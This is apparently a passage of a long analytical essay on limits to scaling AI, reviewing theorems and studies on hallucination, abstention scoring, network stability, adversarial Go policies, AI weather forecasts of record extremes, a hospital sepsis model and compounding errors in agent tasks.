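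As Mohsin and colleagues point out, programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate. Many loops are easy to judge, but people have no general method for the hard ones either. For example, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. The theorem therefore doesn't show that there is anything people can do and machines can't.

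Xu and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply to a model that can decline to answer. They accept that a model may say "I don't know" any number of times, and that one that never answers never hallucinates. They also concede that the theorem doesn't cover a model with access to outside sources, such as a database or a calculator, because such a model has information about the correct answers beyond its training examples. They conclude that nobody should let a language model make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids or human control.

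A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still err very rarely. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth will err about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough correct training data can make the error rate as small as anyone likes, even where the diagonal argument applies. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits that Xu and colleagues describe.

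The program in the proof memorises its training examples and returns a blank for everything else. With enough examples, those examples will include almost every question anyone asks. For questions of up to 20 characters, made from 26 letters and a space, the formula requires about 10^34 examples to be 99% sure of an error rate below 1%, whereas Chinchilla was trained on about 10^12 tokens.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the worst case if it assumes nothing about which answers are correct. They don't think real models need so much data, because language has structure that a model can exploit, but they admit that this structure is hard to state in a form that a proof could use. Their theorem is a good answer to the diagonal argument, but neither predicts how often a model will be wrong.

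### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) predicts a rate of hallucination for facts that follow no rule. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often.

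Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. Treating the removed statement as the next one to arrive, we can estimate that about 20% of future birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. This reasoning goes back to Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

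About 20% of future statements will contain a birthday that is absent from the training data, so about 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model generates will also be new. Nothing in the data distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the expected error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%. A model that only repeated its training data would make no mistakes, but it wouldn't be calibrated, because it would assign no probability to new birthdays.

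The number of parameters doesn't appear in this calculation. More data can help, because a person mentioned a second time no longer counts as seen once, but new text also introduces new people. Kalai and Vempala note that for many skewed distributions, in which a few names are very common and most are rare, the share that appears once stays about constant as the data grow. A model can therefore learn millions more birthdays and still invent birthdays at the same rate.

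The floor doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or to answers that follow from rules, such as sums, so it doesn't cover some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases, and describe made-up book and article titles as a notable problem. But even a little-known article usually appears in several indexes and on its author's web page, so they see no statistical reason for a model to invent article titles. They suggest limited model capacity may be one cause.

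Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and may say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question, W is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays, s is 0.20 and W is 364. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees a minimum error rate, or floor, of 18.9%. With a million examples, the guaranteed floor is only 7.7%, because the correction for chance is larger. The paper also proves that some calibrated method would keep errors to about 20%, so with a billion examples the floor is close to the best achievable rate.

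Kalai and colleagues derive this kind of floor from a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half the test statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task by accepting statements it gives a probability above some threshold. In the birthday example, it would reject the 20% of true statements that it has never seen, and so get 10% of the test wrong. They prove that a calibrated model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on this task, which again gives 20%.

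The same reduction covers errors that better models can remove. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because the model reads tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word before answering, reliably gets it right. More inference compute solved this problem, but a model would still need to look up an unfamiliar person's birthday.

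### Saying "I don't know"

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" about everyone missing from its training data, but it then no longer matches the distribution of the text, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models. They prove that whenever δ is above zero, a simple adjustment to the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. Minimizing the loss that scaling laws track thus pushes a base model towards calibration, and so towards making up birthdays.

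Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, including the GPQA science questions and the SWE-bench programming tasks. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

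They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes the break-even confidence 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

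Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model faces 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 600 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 200, and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 200.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 710 | 290 | 0 | 710 | −160 |
| Answer only above 75% confidence | 570 | 30 | 400 | 570 | 480 |

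Abstaining removes almost 90% of the wrong answers, but it leaves 400 questions unanswered, including 140 that the model would have answered correctly. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays missing from the training data, abstaining loses far fewer correct answers because the model would have guessed only one in 365 correctly.

The policy also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Training meant to make a model more useful can therefore make its confidence a worse guide to when it should abstain. Their account of why hallucinations persist is plausible, but they infer it from the scoring rules. Training the same model under both kinds of scoring and comparing the results would be a stronger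 test.

Looking up the missing fact is often better than abstaining, because it can raise the reliability ceiling that Majumdar describes. The formula for that ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If eight diagnoses are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the symptoms in the prompt leave two equally likely diagnoses, 1 bit remains and R* is 2/3. The best possible guess is then right only half the time, so the ceiling R* is not an accuracy rate. A blood test that distinguishes the two diagnoses would raise the ceiling to 1, but a larger model with the same prompt would still be guessing. Readers may disagree about what makes a poem good, however, and no extra context would resolve that.

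In June 2026, Majumdar looked for such ceilings in benchmark results, counting a benchmark as saturated if the top five models had nearly the same score. On highly saturated mathematics tests, the top scores were close to perfect. Most writing tests were saturated at scores well below the maximum, as were some question-answering tests with ambiguous questions, such as Natural Questions. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were high but varied more among the top models.

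That pattern fits the theory, but scores can also stall below the maximum because the answer key contains mistakes or because developers have stopped trying to improve on an old test. The results are better evidence that tasks differ than that any particular score is the highest a model can reach.

### Learning human-like intelligence

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which argues against treating AI systems as models of the human mind. They claimed to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

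One argument concerns an imagined engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately somewhat more often than chance. The argument is that a fast method for doing this would also solve problems that most complexity theorists believe have no fast solution. This matters to the case for scale because such a problem would outgrow any increase in compute that developers could afford.

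Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The abstract and introduction of the paper containing the proof refer to examples of human behaviour, but the proof itself, in the appendix, allows examples from any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The examples could be encrypted messages paired with their decrypted versions. A computer with the key can produce these pairs easily, but a learner without it would have to break the code.

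Unsurprisingly, no method can learn every distribution of this kind. To apply the result to human intelligence, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Otherwise the same reasoning would prove that computers can't learn to recognise handwritten digits, though they have done so for decades. The progress of language models is evidence that human text is much easier to learn from than encrypted messages.

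Guerzhoy doubts that this style of proof can succeed, though he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. A repaired proof would have to describe human-like behaviour exactly and show that it is hard to learn even for methods designed to exploit its structure. Suzuki and colleagues met the same difficulty. A theorem that assumes nothing about the data covers cases far harder than real ones, while a more realistic theorem needs assumptions that are difficult to state and justify.

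### The five limits of Mohsin and colleagues

Mohsin and colleagues combine many of these arguments to argue that scale faces five fundamental limits. Only their argument about hallucination includes theorems that apply to every program. They say the other four depend on "architectural constraints and data entropy", which developers can change.

| Limit | Main causes proposed | Kind of argument |
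|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Unanswerable questions, finite models, too few examples of rare facts | Theorems about all programs, statistical bounds and measurements |
| Context compression: models make poor use of long texts | Too few long texts in training, position signals that blur together, attention spread too thinly | Formulas for particular designs |
| Reasoning degradation | Training that rewards likely text over valid inference | Explanation of observed failures |
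| Retrieval fragility: models make poor use of documents they look up | Irrelevant passages and a limited number of tokens | Information theory, given a fixed token budget |
| Multimodal misalignment: models combine text and images badly | Language dominates training, and image processing adapts too little | Explanation of observed failures |

The claim about reasoning has held up least well. Mohsin and colleagues attribute reasoning errors partly to the lack of an explicit training objective for reasoning, but reinforcement learning with checkable answers now provides something close to one in mathematics and programming. Their claim that retrieving more material reduces the information about the answer also needs a qualification. A larger collection of documents can't contain less information than a smaller collection within it. The loss must therefore come from cutting documents to fit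 the token budget or from the model failing to use the documents it receives, and developers can work on both.

Some of the hallucination theorems are also weaker than they look. The printed proof, meant to show that every model fails infinitely often, assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one question designed to defeat it, not infinitely many. The conclusion still holds, because Xu and colleagues' construction proves it.

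Another of their theorems is that a model with a fixed number of parameters can't store unlimited arbitrary facts. This is true but gives little indication of where the limit lies. One birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people would fit in 8.5 gigabytes, not counting the names. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Models don't store facts as compactly as a database does, but a shortage of training examples is a more likely obstacle than a shortage of space.

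Mohsin and colleagues try to calculate how many examples a model needs. For m unrelated yes-or-no facts, an error rate of at most ε and a probability of failure of at most δ, they say the number must grow at least as fast as

(m/ε²) × log(m/δ)

With a million facts, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 170 billion examples, ignoring a constant factor. But their proof treats a standard formula for how many examples are enough as if it gave the number required. If all the facts are equally common and the examples are correct, a program that memorises the examples needs only about 17 million of them for a 95% chance of covering every fact.

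Their conclusion about rare facts still holds, because some facts are much rarer than others. A fact that makes up one in a trillion training statements will appear only about once in a training set of a trillion statements. Mohsin and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy was above 90% on very popular subjects and below 40% on obscure ones. Their text defines an obscure person as someone with fewer than 10 Wikipedia page views a day, but their chart caption puts the cut-off at 100. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures illustrate the problem but may not reflect the accuracy of current models.

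They also argue that mistakes in the training data set a floor on hallucination even with unlimited data, and estimate that 2–3% of the claims in common web collections are demonstrably false. Whether there is such a floor depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If a hundred pages state a fact and three of them get it wrong, a model that gives the most common answer will be right. Suzuki and colleagues note that their positive result requires only that the most frequent answer in the training data be acceptable. Mistakes that outnumber correct statements are a more serious problem, as are facts that have changed since the data were collected, because old pages may outnumber new ones.

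Mohsin and colleagues conclude that failures "scale with capability". Their theorems don't support this, because a limit that holds for models of every size is no reason to expect larger models to fail more. Supporting the claim would require testing models of different sizes on the same questions and counting confident errors separately from abstentions.

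## Stability and unfamiliar conditions

A model can also fail on questions that can be answered from its training data. Sometimes a tiny change in the input completely changes the output. A system is stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Other failures occur under distribution shift, when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in its training data. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a summer may be hotter than any on record. Some further limit theorems concern instability, and distribution shift accounts for many of the deployment failures that critics of scaling cite.

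### A curve fitted to half a year

Suppose a town's temperature follows a perfect wave, 10°C above the annual average at midsummer and 10°C below it at midwinter. Someone measures it only in the warm half of the year, between the spring and autumn equinoxes. She draws a parabola, which has three adjustable parameters, through three evenly spaced measurements, and a curve with five parameters through five evenly spaced measurements. The temperatures below are relative to the annual average.

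| | Largest error in the warm half-year | Prediction for midwinter | Prediction for the next spring equinox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parameters | 0.56°C | −30°C | −80°C |
| Five parameters | 0.02°C | −2.5°C | +85°C |
| True temperature | | −10°C | 0°C |

The extra parameters and measurements cut the error in the warm months about thirtyfold. They also bring the midwinter prediction closer, but by the next spring both curves give absurd predictions. A test using only warm days would give the second curve a nearly perfect score.

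More measurements from the warm months would hardly help, since the second curve already matches them. Winter measurements would help a great deal, and so would building in the fact that seasons repeat. If a wave with a one-year period and an adjustable height is fitted to a single midsummer reading, it is right all year round. So when a real system fails outside its training conditions, it matters whether the fix is a bigger model, different data or structure that the designer supplies.

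### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is faster if the scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, but many different images are then consistent with the same measurements. Neural networks can fill in the missing information, but they sometimes do so incorrectly. Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, reproduce results from a 2020 competition run by Facebook and New York University. One network added a false blood vessel to a brain scan, and another added a false fold. Many entrants also struggled to adapt their networks to scans from a different manufacturer's machines.

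No method can be both stable and accurate on every possible image. For example, a scanner might record only one number from a two-pixel image, the first pixel plus 1.001 times the second. The image (1, 0) then gives a reading of 1, and (0, 1) gives 1.001. A method that gets both right has to switch from one image to the other when the reading changes by 0.001, which noise could easily cause. A method that always answers (½, ½) is perfectly stable but gets both images wrong.

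Scientists usually get round this by assuming that the image is sparse, meaning that most of its values are zero once they write it in a suitable form. From all the images that match the measurements closely enough, they choose the one whose values are smallest in total:

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η

Here x is the image, A is a matrix that describes how the scanner measures, y is the list of measurements and η is the permitted mismatch. ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x, and ‖Ax − y‖₂ is the ordinary distance between the predicted and actual measurements.

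Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, asked whether an algorithm can train a network to solve this problem and two close relatives. They prove that an accurate network always exists. But they also prove that for any whole number K of at least 3, there is a collection of such problems for which all of the following hold:

- No training algorithm can produce networks accurate to K decimal places across the collection. An algorithm that makes random choices can't do it with a probability above one half.
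- Some algorithm can reach K − 1 decimal places, but there is no upper limit on the training data it may need.
- Some algorithm can reach K − 2 decimal places with a fixed amount of training data, which can be as little as one example.

A computer works with A and y to a finite number of digits, but the right answer can depend on digits it has not yet read. In a simple example with two unknowns, the solution must satisfy ax₁ + bx₂ = 1, where a and b are both close to 1. The smallest solution is about (1, 0) if a is slightly larger than b, and about (0, 1) if b is slightly larger. An algorithm that reads 1.000000 for both can read more digits, but if a and b are equal it will never find a difference, and it must eventually stop and give an answer. The unread digits could still make either (1, 0) or (0, 1) correct, and no answer is close to both.

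Neither a larger network nor more compute supplies the missing digits. According to *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, a preprint of the same work, the barrier would remain even for an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem. This limit theorem is unusually strong because it covers every architecture and training method.

The theorem is also narrow. It concerns specially constructed collections of problems in which a system has to recover hidden values from incomplete measurements, and the barrier may lie at a decimal place too small to matter in practice. Colbrook and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples, each with 19 measurements of 20 unknown values. In a collection with the barrier at the first decimal place, the networks' errors were 0.30 and 0.26, and more precise inputs did not reduce them. With the barrier at the sixth place,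 the errors were 0.000003 and 0.0000015, which are too small to matter to a radiologist. The theorem also doesn't show that an everyday image classifier or language model must be unstable, because those systems don't solve this kind of problem.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) comes closer to ordinary uses of neural networks. It proves that for many simple classification problems, any training procedure with a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. The proof assumes a fixed architecture, so it may not apply when a developer can change the network to suit the problem.

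Colbrook and colleagues also showed how to avoid this problem in image recovery. If the scanner's measurements keep sparse images distinguishable from one another, an algorithm can build a stable network with n layers whose error is at most about δ + e^(−n), where δ covers measurement noise and any departure of the image from sparsity. Adding ten layers divides the second term by about 22,000. They describe the necessary conditions as typical of MRI in the preprint. The networks' layers carry out the steps of a known optimisation method, so mathematical structure provided the stability that training alone could not.

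Stability isn't enough to deal with distribution shift, though. The preprint also describes a network that its developers trained only on pictures made of ellipses. The network was fairly stable, but when a picture contained a kind of detail missing from the training set, it washed that detail out almost entirely.

### A theorem in favour of scale

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that points the other way. They measure stability by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest change in a system's output per unit of change in its input. A stable system has a small L. For a network that fits its training data very closely, they show that, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

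L ≥ √(nd/p)

n is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions of each input (for an image, the number of pixels) and p is the number of parameters. Adding parameters lowers the bound, so larger networks can be more stable.

The MNIST collection, for example, contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. A network with 60,000 parameters, one for each image, has roughly enough to fit the data, but its L must be at least √784, or 28. With 470,000 parameters the bound falls to 10, and with 47 million it falls to 1. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as just fitting the data.

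The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many kinds of high-dimensional data that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. But the training labels contain random noise, so a function that fits them closely has to take different values at many scattered points. The chance that any given function fits the labels this closely is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

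Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an experiment on MNIST, but warn that the comparison is "highly speculative". They replace the number of pixels, 784, with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because the pixels in an image depend heavily on one another. The law then requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiment, the share of images that networks still classified correctly after small, deliberate changes rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, a similar estimate gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for stability on ImageNet by 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion, so they may have been too small.

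The law makes size necessary for stability but not sufficient. A network with enough parameters can still be unstable, and training may never find the stable solution, which is the kind of failure Colbrook and colleagues proved for their problems. The two theorems are therefore compatible. Bubeck and Sellke assume weights of moderate size and measure error on numerical outputs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers the case without the assumption about weights, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers, too, need far more parameters than fitting the data requires.

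The law's relevance to language models is doubtful. It applies only when a network's training error falls below the noise level in the data. A language model trained on most of its text only once doesn't usually fit the data that closely, because its loss stays above the floor E in the Chinchilla formula. If the law did apply, following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase parameters and data in proportion would leave n/p, and therefore the bound, unchanged. Scaling would then improve stability only if developers made models larger than that advice recommends.

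### Go programs and unusual play

Go programs play far better than any human, so low capability can't explain their failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it would lose to an ordinary amateur. It lures KataGo into forming a ring around some of its opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

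The positions are legal but so odd that they rarely come up when a program trains by playing against itself. An opponent who steers the game into them is causing distribution shift on purpose, and the weakness doesn't show in an average over normal games because normal opponents don't play this way.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. Two trained KataGo on examples of the attack, one using positions constructed by people and the other using games against a series of newly trained attackers. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision Transformer, in case convolution was causing the problem. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but none withstood attackers trained against them. In one case the attacker needed only a slight variation on its old strategy and 8% of the compute used for the defence.

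More data of the right kind therefore fixed the failure that researchers already knew about, but not closely related ones. Changing the built-in structure didn't fix the problem either. The paper describes Go as an unusually favourable case, because a program can become harder to exploit without getting worse at ordinary play. The results show that a system can be far above human level on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit, but they don't establish what a much larger network would do.

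### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison of learning from data and building in structure. Physics-based models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. AI models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast learn from decades of past weather, and now often forecast better on average. Record-breaking weather tests whether they can also forecast conditions more extreme than those they learned from.

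*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counts a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 at the same place in the same calendar month. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records on land, with each place and time counted separately. Over the whole year, two of the three AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, a high-resolution physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but on the records alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time.

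The AI models also forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES had much smaller errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018, and concluded that the AI models had a systematic problem with extrapolation.

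In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison had mixed two kinds of forecast. The AI models in that comparison were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 60% chance of 38°C and a 40% chance of 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 39.6°C, so a model that judged the odds perfectly would still not forecast a record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

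Wessel and colleagues instead tested WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, two AI models that produce dozens of forecasts for the same moment. They compared the models' forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts, both as issued and after a standard statistical correction. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

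| Forecasts | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set, half a day to five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI models also gave accurate probabilities for heat records, whereas almost one and a half times as many records occurred as the uncorrected physics-based forecasts implied. So physical equations did not guarantee good forecasts of unprecedented heat. A simple correction formula, fitted to two years of past forecasts, removed most of the physics-based model's underestimate, but the AI models still had better Brier scores.

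The result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather, each contained more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but agreed on only 317,268. The table uses the operational analysis. Against ERA5, the same AI models had no consistent advantage. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again did better. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% that were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set. Part of that shortfall must come from comparing a forecast for a whole grid cell with a thermometer reading at one spot.

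The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out a problem with extrapolation. They also define records against a 1979–2017 baseline. Developers often tune operational AI models on later years, so some of the heat that counted as a record in 2022 may not have been new to the models.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

Experiments that change the training data show more clearly whether a model can extrapolate. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues trained versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. These versions could not forecast a category 5 storm. When the researchers removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast category 5 storms there because it had learned about them from other oceans.

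*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged over the area around the city reached about 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest figure for that area in GraphCast's training data was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained storms of the same type with equal or heavier rain in other parts of the northern hemisphere, so the forecast may not have required extrapolation.

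To find out whether GraphCast depended on those storms, Sun and colleagues trained it further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm but left the Dubai data unchanged. The new version still forecast the winds and pressure patterns correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm. Sun and colleagues call learning from distant events "translocation", and found no evidence that the model could extrapolate from weaker storms.

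GraphCast also underpredicted rainfall near the top of the range in its training data. For five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to a tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns before fine detail, which blurs the heaviest rain. More examples would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second, for which they recommend changing the training method.

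Other tests of cyclone forecasts have had mixed results. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall, but not on rare tracks with a sudden turn. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) used 178 tropical cyclones to test newer AI models that produce sets of forecasts. The two operational models improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide.

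AI forecasts of heat records were worse than physics-based ones in the tests by Zhang and colleagues but better in the later tests by Wessel and colleagues, largely because the second group tested models that forecast a range of outcomes and judged them on that range. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, changing the data clearly made a difference. None of the three studies isolated the effect of more parameters. All of these AI models also rely on physics indirectly, since ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, and similar systems supply the starting conditions for each forecast.

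Zhang and colleagues suggest training AI models on extreme weather generated by physics-based models, which can produce plausible storms and heatwaves that nobody has yet observed. This would add scale in the form of more data, but the data would come from equations. They also suggest hybrid models that keep the physical laws and use neural networks for some components. The hardest case is still an event stronger than any of its kind anywhere in the training data, and the evidence for built-in physics is strongest for such events.

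### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters across three health systems. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

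At an alarm threshold that Epic recommended, the model raised alarms in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven alarms in eight were false. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Wong and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. It was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

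The gap probably had other causes besides the new hospital. Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun, the figure rose to 0.80, which suggests that the model was partly detecting that doctors were already responding. An alarm is of little use after doctors have noticed the sepsis, but it can still raise the model's score in a developer's own test.

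This history is weak evidence about scale, though it is often cited against AI in general. The model was a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the results, and it was tiny compared with a modern neural network. A larger model trained on the same records and the same definition of sepsis could have learned the same unhelpful signal more accurately. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it, which reduces the difference between training and use. Training on local records doesn't protect a hospital when its patients, equipment or doctors' habits later change, so someone has to keep checking the alarm against what happens to the patients.

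## Chained steps, interacting agents and shared infrastructure

Epic's model scored each patient separately, so a false alarm for one patient didn't affect the next patient's score. Many newer systems have parts that are coupled, which means an error in one place can cause errors elsewhere. An agent's tenth step builds on its first nine, agents in a team act on one another's messages, and every self-driving car in a city depends on the same electricity grid. If coupling turns small error rates into large ones, models could keep improving and still fail at most long or complicated jobs.

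### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The probabilities multiply, as they did for the ten-token answers in which every token had to be right, so the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

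By the same formula, small improvements in reliability per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes the 100 steps 90% of the time. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which rises from 69 at 99% to 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times longer. Compounding is an argument against scale only if something stops the error rate per step from falling.

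An agent's surroundings might limit what it can do, even if its model is larger. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) describe an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If the websites it uses respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% per step, the success rate falls to 26%. A larger model can't correct an out-of-date stock figure that it has no way to check. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, and they want commercial platforms to become more predictable for agents. Their calculation leaves out retries, though, and a buyer who finds one supplier out of stock can usually try another.

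### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. For most of its software tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

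Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves over equal stretches of time, as a radioactive substance decays. If T is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length

T × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The predicted 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR measured horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

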